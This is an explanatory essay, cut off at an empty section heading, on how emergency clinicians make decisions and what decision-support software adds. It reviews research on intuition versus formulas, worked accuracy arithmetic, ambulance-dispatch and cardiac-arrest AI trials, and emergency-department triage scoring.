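# Decision support and clinical judgement in emergency care

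## How emergency decisions are made and what decision support adds

Emergency medicine is the care of patients who come without an appointment and may be in danger. It begins with the call for an ambulance and continues in the hospital's emergency department. US emergency departments receive about 155 million visits a year, and roughly 13% of these end in admission to hospital (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*). Much of the work is finding the seriously ill among a much larger number of people with similar complaints.

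A decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a score, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Some systems do arithmetic that a nurse could do on paper. Others use models trained on years of hospital records, or language models that produce a written response to the patient's notes. What a system adds depends on the decision it supports and how well clinicians make that decision without it.

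### From the call to the disposition

In a hypothetical case, a woman phones for an ambulance because her 68-year-old mother has been "not right" since the morning. She says her mother is weak and a little breathless but has no pain. The call handler has no measurements, only the address, the daughter's description and anything else audible on the call, such as breathing in the background. On that basis, the handler decides how urgent the call is, and a dispatcher chooses which crew to send.

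The paramedics are the first to see her and take measurements. Her pulse is 96, her breathing rate 22, her systolic blood pressure 108 and her temperature 37.4°C. A sensor on her finger gives an oxygen saturation of 95%. She is alert. They record an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and read the labels on the medicine boxes in the kitchen. They then decide whether she needs to go to hospital, which one to take her to, and whether to ring ahead.

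At the emergency department, a nurse does triage, which means deciding the order in which patients are seen based on urgency. The nurse has a few minutes, a fresh set of the same measurements, the crew's account and a look at the patient. An emergency physician then takes a fuller history, examines her, reads her old records if the hospital can access them, and chooses tests. Treatment often starts before the results come back. The last decision is the disposition, which is whether to discharge her, admit her to a ward or admit her to intensive care. A senior physician usually makes it, sometimes after arguing with ward staff. By then the physician has blood results, perhaps a scan, and several hours of observations of how she responded. The decision also depends on whether a bed is free and whether the daughter can stay the night.

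So the decisions made with the least information come first, and they limit the later ones. If the call handler gives her a low priority and she waits for hours, nobody who treats her later can undo that delay.

The measurements are also less reliable than they look. Laghi, Shaikh and Caccani (2024), in *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles*, note that a fingertip oximeter can be wrong by four percentage points or more in either direction. Given this error and the way blood takes up oxygen, a reading of 95% is compatible with an arterial oxygen pressure of 130 mmHg, which suggests healthy lungs, or 61 mmHg, which suggests lungs in trouble. The error also varies by race. In one study they cite, of more than 45,000 patients under anaesthesia, the device gave a reassuring reading while true saturation was dangerously low in 2.1% of Black patients and 1.1%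 of White patients.

### Tacit knowledge

A triage nurse may glance at a woman and move her up the queue but, when asked why, be able to say only that she looked ill. Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person can do or recognise without being able to state it fully. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy and wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His stock example was a cyclist who keeps his balance with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how he does it.

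Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. The cyclist focuses on the ride and is aware of his many small muscle movements only through what they contribute to it. If he focuses on the movements themselves, he can no longer ride properly. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until he learns to apply it at the bedside. There he comes to recognise the disease roughly as one recognises a face, without being able to list the features.

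Laghi and colleagues take the strong position that no algorithm with numbers at each branch can ever settle when to intubate a patient, that is, to put a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can take over breathing. They say an experienced physician at the bedside senses far more than they can put into words, and would judge the patient very differently if they only heard about the case by telephone. They describe a 73-year-old man with COVID-19 whose oxygen saturation was in the 80s and sometimes fell into the 70s. Published thresholds for intubation range from 92% down to 85%, and he would have been intubated under most of them. His doctors saw him watching television and chatting to his family on the phone, and they held off. He went home without being intubated.

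It is a good story, but it describes only one patient, chosen by people who already held the view. The sign they relied on most, whether the patient's thinking stayed clear, could be written down by a nurse every hour. That suggests a distinction that Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge*, take from the philosophical literature, between tacit knowledge that cannot be put into words and tacit knowledge that merely goes unsaid and could still be recorded.

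*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the cues, which were then included in a training course. Part of what had seemed like intuition could therefore be written down, but software cannot use such knowledge until someone records it.

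### One option at a time

Polanyi's account does not explain how an expert gets from cues to action when there is no time to think. The psychologist Gary Klein and his team studied this question by interviewing 26 firefighters who had commanded at fires and had an average of 23 years' experience (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). Each described one difficult incident, and across these incidents the interviewers identified 156 points at which the commander could have done something else. They found signs that he had weighed two options against each other at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, he had recognised the situation as a familiar type and known the usual response. According to a first-person account of the work from the USDA Forest Service, the commanders did not think of this as deciding and told the researchers that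 they simply followed procedures.

Klein's team called the result the recognition-primed decision model. The expert recognises a pattern, and one plausible course of action comes to mind with it. He imagines carrying it out, in this building with this wind, to see whether it would work. If it would, he acts. If he sees a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and if he cannot easily fix it, he drops it and tests the next most plausible one in the same way. He takes the first option that will work, which need not be the best.

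The interviewers probed for deliberation first and accepted another description only when they could not find any, so their questioning is unlikely to have produced the finding. But the interviews relied on memories, some of them months old, and the 12% and 80% figures describe how the commanders made decisions without measuring how good those decisions were.

Something very similar happens in urgent care. Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo (2025), in *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, studied 67 decisions at a British hospital where senior doctors take telephone referrals and decide where each patient should go. Irvine, a consultant in acute medicine, recorded her thoughts during six of them. In one, a paramedic rang about a 42-year-old woman with chest pain. Irvine immediately thought of the outpatient clinic, then looked for reasons it might be the wrong choice. Three dangerous possibilities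 remained: a heart problem, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. She ruled out two using a letter from a recent hospital visit and the third using an old chest X-ray, and arranged outpatient tests.

The other consultants also considered one solution at a time and deliberately checked each. Trainees mostly produced several solutions and deliberated between them, asked more questions and were less sure of the answer. Irvine relied heavily on the electronic record when making intuitive judgements, so expert judgement and stored data can work together. The consultants also weighed things that no patient's record contains, chiefly how full the department was. They admitted sending more people to the outpatient clinic when the department was crowded. The study did not measure patient outcomes, and it covered only one unit, with a researcher who was also a participant.

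### The case for the formula

The opposing tradition is older than Klein's. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of clinicians, mostly psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole. It counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least equivalent to 60% correct against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. Their experience made little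 or no difference to their accuracy.

A simple formula can outperform a trained clinician partly because it is consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. The experimenter, Lewis Goldberg, built a statistical model of how each clinician made these judgements and used it to classify new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained no information that the clinicians lacked, but applied it the same way every time.

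This evidence is strong but easy to stretch too far, because Grove and Meehl asked only how best to combine data that had already been collected. Supplying those data can require human judgement. One of their own examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. It identified 90% of those who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, yet its 30 items included highly interpretive judgements of the patient's character that only a psychiatric rater could have made. A single tool can therefore use both human perception and a mechanical sum, each for what it does better. For the woman of 68, the case against intuition applies to turning her signs into a probability, and much less to the nurse's noticing that something is wrong.

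### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein admired experts, so they expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. Confidence cannot replace either condition, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the infection he predicted.

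Kahneman and Klein class medicine as a fairly regular environment overall, but say that doctors and nurses are expert at some of their tasks and not at others. The following assessment of which emergency decisions allow for such expertise is inferred from how the work is organised, not from measurements of the feedback staff receive.

Resuscitation gives clinicians the best feedback on their decisions. A physician who gives a drug for a collapsing blood pressure sees within minutes whether it rises. Feedback on diagnosing a heart attack is reasonably good because blood test results arrive within hours, although the physician may have gone off shift by then. The triage nurse learns quickly about a patient who collapses in the waiting room, but rarely about one who waited four hours with a serious condition and survived. The call handler may never find out what was wrong with the caller.

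Discharge seems to give emergency physicians the poorest feedback on their decisions. They usually don't hear back from patients who recover at home, die there or go to another hospital, so they take hearing nothing as a sign of success. Admission can affect the outcome used to judge it. If a 68-year-old woman does well on the ward, her physician cannot tell whether admission saved her or whether she never needed it.

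Kahneman and Klein also say that algorithms should outperform people when cues are weak and can only be used with perfect consistency, and when a task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of human attention. By that reasoning, software should help with predicting deaths weeks ahead and with continuous monitoring of vital signs, and should have least to offer a team in the middle of a resuscitation.

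### Five forms of advice

A fixed rule requires a set action whenever a condition is met, with no gradations. The hospital in Irvine's study had a rule that every patient with suspected COVID-19 should go to a separate department. Two consultants tried to use their judgement instead, to spare their colleagues the work. Their decisions were long and laborious to make, and they felt uneasy about them afterwards. The rule applied to a situation in which the consultants did not yet have expertise.

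A risk score is a number, and the clinician decides what to do about it. The most common one in hospitals is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. The woman of 68 scores 2 for her breathing and 1 each for saturation, blood pressure and pulse. Her total is 5, the usual threshold for an urgent review. If the oximeter reads four points too low, her true total is 4. If it reads four points too high, her true total is 7, the usual threshold for an emergency response. Hospitals use NEWS with ordinary oximeters, so its average performance already includes that error, but her own score may still be wrong. Clinicians can check this arithmetic in their heads and see where the score fits a patient badly. Saleem and colleagues stress that nobody can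 do that with a model that combines several hundred variables, and that explanations generated after a prediction can raise a doctor's confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

An alert is a score that interrupts the clinician when it crosses a threshold. Because alerts appear on the screen during other work, their false alarms are far more disruptive than those of a score the clinician has to look up in the chart.

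A recommendation goes further than a probability by naming an action, such as ordering a particular scan, giving a particular antibiotic or admitting the patient. It also depends on a judgement about what matters, because the right threshold for a scan depends on how bad a missed diagnosis would be, how much the scan would burden or harm the patient, and who else is waiting for the machine.

The newest form of decision support is an opinion from a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can read and write free prose, including medical notes. It can take in the whole case, however disorganised the notes, and list possible diagnoses with its reasons. But it works only from what someone chose to write down, so it misses anything the nurse noticed but didn't record. These models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same notes can produce different answers. They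 therefore lack some of the consistency that let statistical formulas outperform clinicians in Meehl's comparisons.

Apart from simple rules and scores, most of these tools learn from past records in much the same way. Developers collect old visits, perhaps hundreds of thousands. For each one they take the facts available at a chosen moment, such as the end of triage, and a label for what happened later, such as admission to intensive care. The program starts with arbitrary or neutral settings, then repeatedly predicts the labels, measures its error and adjusts the settings to reduce it. The developers then test the finished model on visits they had held back. External validation is a harder test, using patients from a place or period the model was not built on. A language model is first trained on general text to predict the next word, and developers may then adapt it to medical work. These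 methods don't solve the problem of missing feedback. If a patient was sent home and died in another town, and the hospital never heard, her visit is recorded as a success and the model is trained on that wrong label.

### Accuracy and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition it leaves unflagged. A clinician looking at an alert wants to know something else, namely the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is:

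PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a condition is present in 2% of 10,000 visits, and an alert for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 alarms, 160 are true, a predictive value of 14%. In a department with 200 visits a day, the alert would sound about 23 times daily, correctly identifying about three sick patients and missing about one. The predictive value is low because the condition is rare, not because the software is faulty. There are 49 healthy patients for every sick one, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the healthy patients produces far more false alarms than true ones. If the condition were present in 20% of visits,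 67% of the same alert's alarms would be true.

Papers most often report the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing scores because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. For the same reason, it does not show how a score will perform at the threshold used on a shift. One model in Saleem and colleagues' review, built on the records of two Australian emergency departments, had an AUROC of 0.717 and a specificity of 98%, but its sensitivity was 11%, so it missed about nine in ten patients who had the outcome.

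Lowering the threshold for a positive result reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, and clinicians also apply a threshold when they rely on their own judgement. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that when rules and clinicians differ, the likely reason is that they use different thresholds. For example, a doctor may catch more heart attacks than a score does because the doctor is more willing to admit people who are not having one.

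### Four tests

The first requirement of any decision support system is accuracy, which should be compared with that of the clinicians who would otherwise decide, on the same patients and with the information available at the time. Accuracy is also the easiest property to study, because researchers can use existing records.

The next question is whether the advice changed what anyone did. An accurate warning adds nothing if the nurse has already moved the patient to the front of the queue. Saleem and colleagues found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with fitting the software into records and routines, and with involving clinicians, than with the algorithm's performance alone.

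Changing a decision does not necessarily benefit the patient, because the new decision can be worse or make no difference to the outcome. There is much less evidence on benefit to patients. Saleem and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2025 and could assess 20 of them for real-world evaluation. Eight had tested a system live or prospectively, and seven had only retrospective data.

The fourth test is answerability, meaning who must explain and answer for the outcome when someone follows wrong advice or overrides correct advice. A clinician's signature settles this less than it seems to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

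## Choosing which caller gets the next ambulance

When two or three people are waiting for an ambulance and only one crew is free, a dispatcher has to choose between them knowing only what the callers said on the phone. In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, this mostly affects callers whom a nurse has already judged not to need lights and sirens, because dispatchers usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most serious calls. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a computed risk score improves the choice, in a trial called MADLAD that ran from February 2021 to December 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched for research published since January 2021 and found only one other randomised trial, a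 Danish one on cardiac arrest.

### Turning a phone call into a score

The nurse who takes the call works through scripted questions on a computer and types notes. The MADLAD model converts this record into 2,367 predictors. Of these, 861 each represent a particular answer to a particular question, and 1,432 each represent a word or a pair of neighbouring words in the notes. The other 74 cover call type, the patient's age and sex, the location and the time.

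The coding of the notes is crude, registering that "weak" or "not eating" appears but ignoring the rest of the sentence. A word or pair of words also had to occur more than 500 times in past notes to become a predictor, so unusual details are left out, however informative they are. Adding the notes still improved the predictions. An earlier version of the tool did not use the notes. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) checked that version against past records in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*.

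The model uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. The method works well when some questions go unanswered and when the significance of one answer depends on another, as breathlessness does on age. The model estimates the probabilities of four outcomes separately, then combines them with weights of 4:2:1:1.

Suppose the two people waiting are the weak, slightly breathless woman of 68 from the previous section and a man of 79 who has fallen in his bathroom and probably broken his hip. The probabilities below are invented, and the composite is a simple weighted average.

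| Outcome | Weight | Woman, 68 | Man, 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew finds abnormal airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 | 35% | 10% |
| Transport to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Treatment by the crew, or a call ahead to the hospital | 1 | 45% | 90% |
| Admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days | 1 | 55% | 95% |
| Composite score | | 32.5% | 29.4% |

Her score is (4 × 35 + 2 × 10 + 45 + 55) ÷ 8, which is slightly higher than his, so she gets the ambulance. With equal weights, he would have got it, by 50% to 36%, because he is almost certain to need pain relief and a hospital bed. Choosing the weights therefore means judging what urgency is. Spangler and colleagues chose weights that made the composite behave like NEWS, the points total for abnormal vital signs, on past cases.

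### What happened when dispatchers saw it

When an ambulance came free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. The server then showed or hid the model's choice at random. If it showed the choice, a red mark meant high confidence and an orange one low confidence. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and was free to disagree with the model. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS, or tied for the highest, when a crew measured it.

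Across 1,245 such situations, involving 2,764 patients, dispatchers were correct 68.3% of the time with the score and 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). That is about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by only about 7 percentage points without the score and by about 13 with it.

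The evidence for this gain is fragile. Spangler and colleagues planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also lost 250 situations because patients, who learned of the trial by post afterwards, declined to take part. They filled in missing vital signs using a statistical method with a random element, and they acknowledge that changing the method's starting number can determine whether the result is statistically significant.

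There was a further problem with the randomisation. The group that saw the score had 660 situations and the other had 585, an unlikely split if each had an equal chance. Dispatchers may have pressed the button again when it showed them no score. The software was designed to detect this, and the researchers discarded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance went out before the next attempt; 200 of those had been assigned to the group without advice. Patients in the two groups looked similar, so the effect on the results may be small, but Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. If dispatchers did press again, they wanted the advice, which can't be assumed of people given decision support.

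Dispatchers used the model's advice, sending the ambulance to the patient it chose 80.9% of the time when they could see its choice, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. They also seem to have decided faster with the advice, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

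Had dispatchers followed the tool every time, 72.2% of their choices would have been correct, 3.9 points more than they achieved. They overrode it in about a fifth of situations, and in those the model's choice would have been correct about 20 points more often than theirs. Dispatchers complied with red marks, which indicated high confidence, about as often as with orange ones (81.7% and 80.3%), although the model's choice had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of red situations and only 67.4% of orange ones. Spangler and colleagues calculated that following the red marks and leaving the orange ones to the dispatchers would have achieved 71.8%. A service that wants to preserve human discretion could therefore do so with very little loss of accuracy, at least by this measure.

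### What dispatchers removed first

Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to exclude any situation in which something other than the patients' medical condition should decide who got the available ambulance. For example, one patient might be much closer to it, be lying outdoors at risk of hypothermia, or already have a nurse with them. Dispatchers also excluded calls received more than 30 minutes apart.

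The model lacked this important knowledge only because no one records it, and some of it would be easy to record. A tick box could cover "outdoors" and a map could supply the distance to the nearest crew. Weighing these facts would still be difficult. Someone would have to decide how many minutes of driving should count against how much risk, and whether a neighbour who used to be a nurse counts as help. The list of such considerations also has no obvious end, which is a good reason to have a person look at the situation before the software ranks anyone.

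The screening also helped the tool, because the trial tested it only after people had removed the cases it was known to handle poorly. The 68.3% accuracy therefore applies to a dispatcher who screens first and then consults a score. Staff in a busy control room could easily skip the screening when a ranking is one click away, but the trial did not test the tool used that way.

The trial did allow the nurses to use what they had heard in the callers' voices, since they could bring it up in the conversation before every decision. If the nurses had often corrected the model's mistakes this way, overriding it should have improved accuracy, but it reduced accuracy instead. That counts against clinical intuition over the telephone, provided that NEWS is a fair measure of who needed the ambulance more.

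### Is NEWS a fair measure of need?

There are good reasons for using NEWS as the standard. Crews measure vital signs without knowing which group a patient was in, and these measurements predict deterioration in many kinds of adult patient. *Medical priority dispatch codes*, a Finnish study, set a precedent by using the first vital signs at the scene to reassess dispatchers' priorities. The MADLAD model was also not trained on NEWS. Spangler and colleagues argue that this keeps the comparison between people and software fair, since neither is judged by a standard it was designed to meet.

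That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the composite resemble NEWS. The dispatchers were trying to send help where it was most needed, and nobody had asked them to guess vital signs. The man with the broken hip might have a NEWS of 1, because pain has quickened his pulse, while the woman has a 5. A dispatcher who sent him the ambulance because he was in agony on a tiled floor, while she was sitting in a chair with her daughter, would have made an error by this measure, though many people would call the decision defensible. Compared with the dispatchers, the model tended to favour older people with general complaints and callers with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, which are problems that raise a NEWS.

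Timing is also a problem, because the patient who waits is measured later and may have got worse or better in the meantime. In the main result, a NEWS of 5 against 4 counts the same as 9 against 0. When Spangler and colleagues measured the gap, patients who got the first ambulance averaged 1.08 NEWS points more than those who waited when dispatchers saw the score, and 0.62 points more when they did not. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

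The researchers' second measure combined the four outcomes the model predicts, including admission and death. At the Uppsala site, dispatchers using the tool sent the ambulance to the patient with the worse outcome 69.6% of the time, against 63.0% without it. The improvement is similar in size to that on the first measure, which is reassuring, but a model ought to do well on the outcomes it was trained on. A more neutral test would have been to have a panel of clinicians read each pair of cases afterwards, without knowing who got the ambulance. MADLAD therefore shows that the score helps dispatchers find the patient with more disturbed vital signs, but whether patients benefited is unknown. The monitoring committee identified no safety incidents, but because the callers were low-priority and waiting times differed by minutes, a trial of this size could hardly have detected a benefit to health.

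### Keeping the model up to date

A model trained on data from one period loses accuracy after nurses adopt new wording in their notes, the script changes, or an epidemic alters who phones and why. This is called performance drift. It is hard to notice from inside a dispatch centre because the software's scores look the same as before.

MADLAD's monitoring committee checked for drift by measuring how closely the risk scores correlated with the NEWS values that crews later recorded, without looking at which group the patients were in. Early in the trial the committee thought it saw a decline, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data on 1 December 2021. They retrained it again on 1 June 2024, when the second site joined, and kept the method the same both times. After each update the correlation showed no steady decline, and the estimated monthly change was close to zero.

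The trial therefore tested three successive versions of a model under supervision. It gives good grounds for thinking that such a tool can stay accurate for nearly four years if someone keeps checking it, but does not support installing one and leaving it unchecked. The check used, a correlation, suits this tool because it shows whether patients are still in the right order, which is all that choosing between them requires. It would not detect a model that had begun to double everyone's predicted risk, an error that would matter a great deal for an alarm triggered above a fixed probability. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend periodic recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match how often the outcomes now occur. None of the 11 model-development studies in their review had assessed calibration or included external validation.

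Retraining the model on data collected while the score is in use could make high-scoring patients look safer than they are, because a high score can bring them an ambulance sooner and leave them in better condition. This effect must have been slight in MADLAD, which influenced few of the region's calls, but it would grow if a service used the score for every decision.

Dispatchers working without the score were neither more nor less accurate at the end than at the beginning, despite years of seeing the model's choices in other cases. That fits Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, in which skill depends on feedback, because the mark on the screen shows dispatchers whom the model would choose but not whether that choice was right.

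### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description, then talk the caller through chest compressions. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for each minute without resuscitation, according to *Race against time*, a Swedish doctoral thesis (Byrsell, 2024). In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that transcribes the call live and recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the system showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or, in the control group, recorded the alert without showing it.

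Over 16 months the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. It failed to process a quarter of all incoming calls because the servers were too small. On the calls it did process, it detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers but raised far more false alarms.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
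| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The randomised comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests for which the software had raised an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers started instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls when they saw the alert and 61.9% when they did not.

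Blomberg and colleagues blame poor compliance and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. That is probably part of the explanation, but the trial's design also left little room for success. It included only arrests that the software had detected, and people detect most of these too. Unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of them, so perfect compliance could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10.

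The alert also came only shortly before dispatchers reached their own conclusion. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, or, when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. They seem to have kept asking questions until they were satisfied. This was reasonable, since more than four in five alerts were false and, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, the software gave no reasons for them. Dispatchers could therefore check an alert only against the call itself.

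If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. That is roughly three extra ambulances a day over 16 months, in a region of 1.8 million people. Sending them may well be worthwhile where crews are free, but in the situations MADLAD studied, each one would have been taken from another caller.

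This may also explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed their tool and the Danish ones largely carried on as before. MADLAD gave advice when a dispatcher asked for it, about a choice the dispatcher had to make anyway, and either option used one ambulance. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation, and acting on it meant sending an ambulance and a doctor's car on a suspicion that was usually wrong.

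Trained auditors reviewed the software's mistakes for *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). In 31% of the cardiac arrests the software missed, the caller had described a completely different condition, in 23% there was a language barrier, and in 28% the caller had said the patient was breathing normally. People whose hearts have just stopped often gasp for a while, and a frightened relative may call that breathing. A dispatcher can ask the caller to describe the breaths, or listen to them over the phone, but software that works only from a transcript has to rely on what the caller says. In 13% of the false alarms, the patient was already dead and beyond resuscitation.

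### After the trials

In recordings of 851 Swedish arrest calls, Byrsell found that a similar model recognised 86% of the arrests in a median of 72 seconds, while dispatchers recognised 84% in a median of 94 seconds. The Copenhagen results showed that a lead on recordings may not persist when working dispatchers use the model. Byrsell's thesis also describes a simpler intervention that may have helped more. After Swedish dispatchers received training and a new structured question system, they recognised 92% of recognisable arrests, up from 85%, and callers began chest compressions under instruction in 75% of cases, up from 61%. However, ambulances went out 22 seconds later. The comparison was with an older system and was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to these results.

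The Danish company Corti made the Copenhagen software. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Seattle's fire department has used Corti's technology for a different purpose on live emergency calls since December 2023. It prompts dispatchers to transfer callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, was one of the researchers on the Copenhagen trial.

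In Seattle, a false alarm can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one, whereas in Copenhagen it sent an ambulance to someone who did not. Callers on Seattle's nurse line may wait hours. One woman waited more than ten in 2022, before the live prompts began, and was later found dead in her flat. The department told Beekman that transfers to the line had risen by 32% with the prompts, and that it had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. The software has apparently changed decisions, but nobody has shown that it improved them. The prompts were also supposed to make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but Sayre has said that they did not.

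The city council began to question the system in September, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) then reported that a 2019 memo had warned of bias against callers because of their accent, disability or race, and that experts wanted the department to suspend the system until it had completed a public evaluation. The Danish audit makes the worry about accents plausible, since nearly a quarter of missed cardiac arrests involved language barriers, though it did not test accents separately.

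A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (reported in Carey, 2026, *Survey*). Respondents wanted centres to use AI first for transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

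## Sorting patients on arrival

A nurse sorts the weak, slightly breathless woman of 68 again when she reaches the hospital, whatever priority the dispatcher gave her. Unlike the dispatcher, the nurse can see her. Many US emergency departments record the nurse's decision as a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. Besides affecting her place in the queue, the level helps determine what type of room she gets and whether a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant treats her, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research.

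### How the index works

The nurse goes through a few questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs something done at once to stay alive, such as help with breathing, is level 1. Otherwise, the nurse asks whether waiting would be unsafe because of a high-risk complaint, new confusion, or severe pain or distress. Those patients are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, imaging and drugs given into a vein. Patients expected to need two or more are level 3, those expected to need one are level 4, and those expected to need none are level 5. Before settling on level 3, the nurse should consider level 2 if an adult has a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

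The woman of 68 does not need immediate life-saving treatment. She will need blood tests and probably a chest X-ray, which puts her at level 3, but her breathing rate of 22 triggers the final check, where the nurse decides whether to move her to level 2. That rate may mean little in someone who is anxious and has just come off an ambulance trolley, but it is more worrying in someone who looks grey and has stopped following the conversation. Patients at level 2 usually get a bed soon, while those at level 3 can spend hours in the waiting room.

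*ELICITED* (2026), a paper on language models as triage interviewers, describes the aim of the triage interview as getting the information that matters most for priority and resources, without a full history or a firm diagnosis. So the nurse asks when the problem began, what changed today, whether anything hurts and what medicines the patient takes, while watching how the patient breathes, sits and answers.

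The index separates the most urgent patients from the least urgent well. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2003 validation of the index's second version at seven emergency departments. Nurses who assessed the same patient generally agreed. Hospitals admitted 83% of patients in the most urgent of the five levels and 4% in the least urgent. The share of patients who died within 60 days fell from 25% in the most urgent level to zero in the least urgent.

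### Two kinds of error

Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority, which can delay treatment for a condition that gets worse by the hour. Over-triage means giving a patient too high a priority, which takes beds, monitors and staff away from others. This harm is hard to see because it falls on whoever waits longer as a result.

In 2023, researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, measured over-triage and under-triage by comparing the levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits with what each visit turned out to require. Basu reports that the level was wrong in 32.2% of visits. Over-triage occurred in 28.9% of visits and under-triage in 3.3%, which still amounted to 176,131 patients.

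Some of that over-triage looks like a mistake only in hindsight. A nurse who gives level 2 to a man with crushing chest pain has made a good decision even if his tests come back normal. The low rate of under-triage is more worrying than it looks, because most emergency patients are not in danger and under-triage would not matter for them. Among patients who went on to need a life-saving intervention, nurses had recognised only about two-thirds as the most urgent cases on arrival.

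### A recommended level on the nurse's screen

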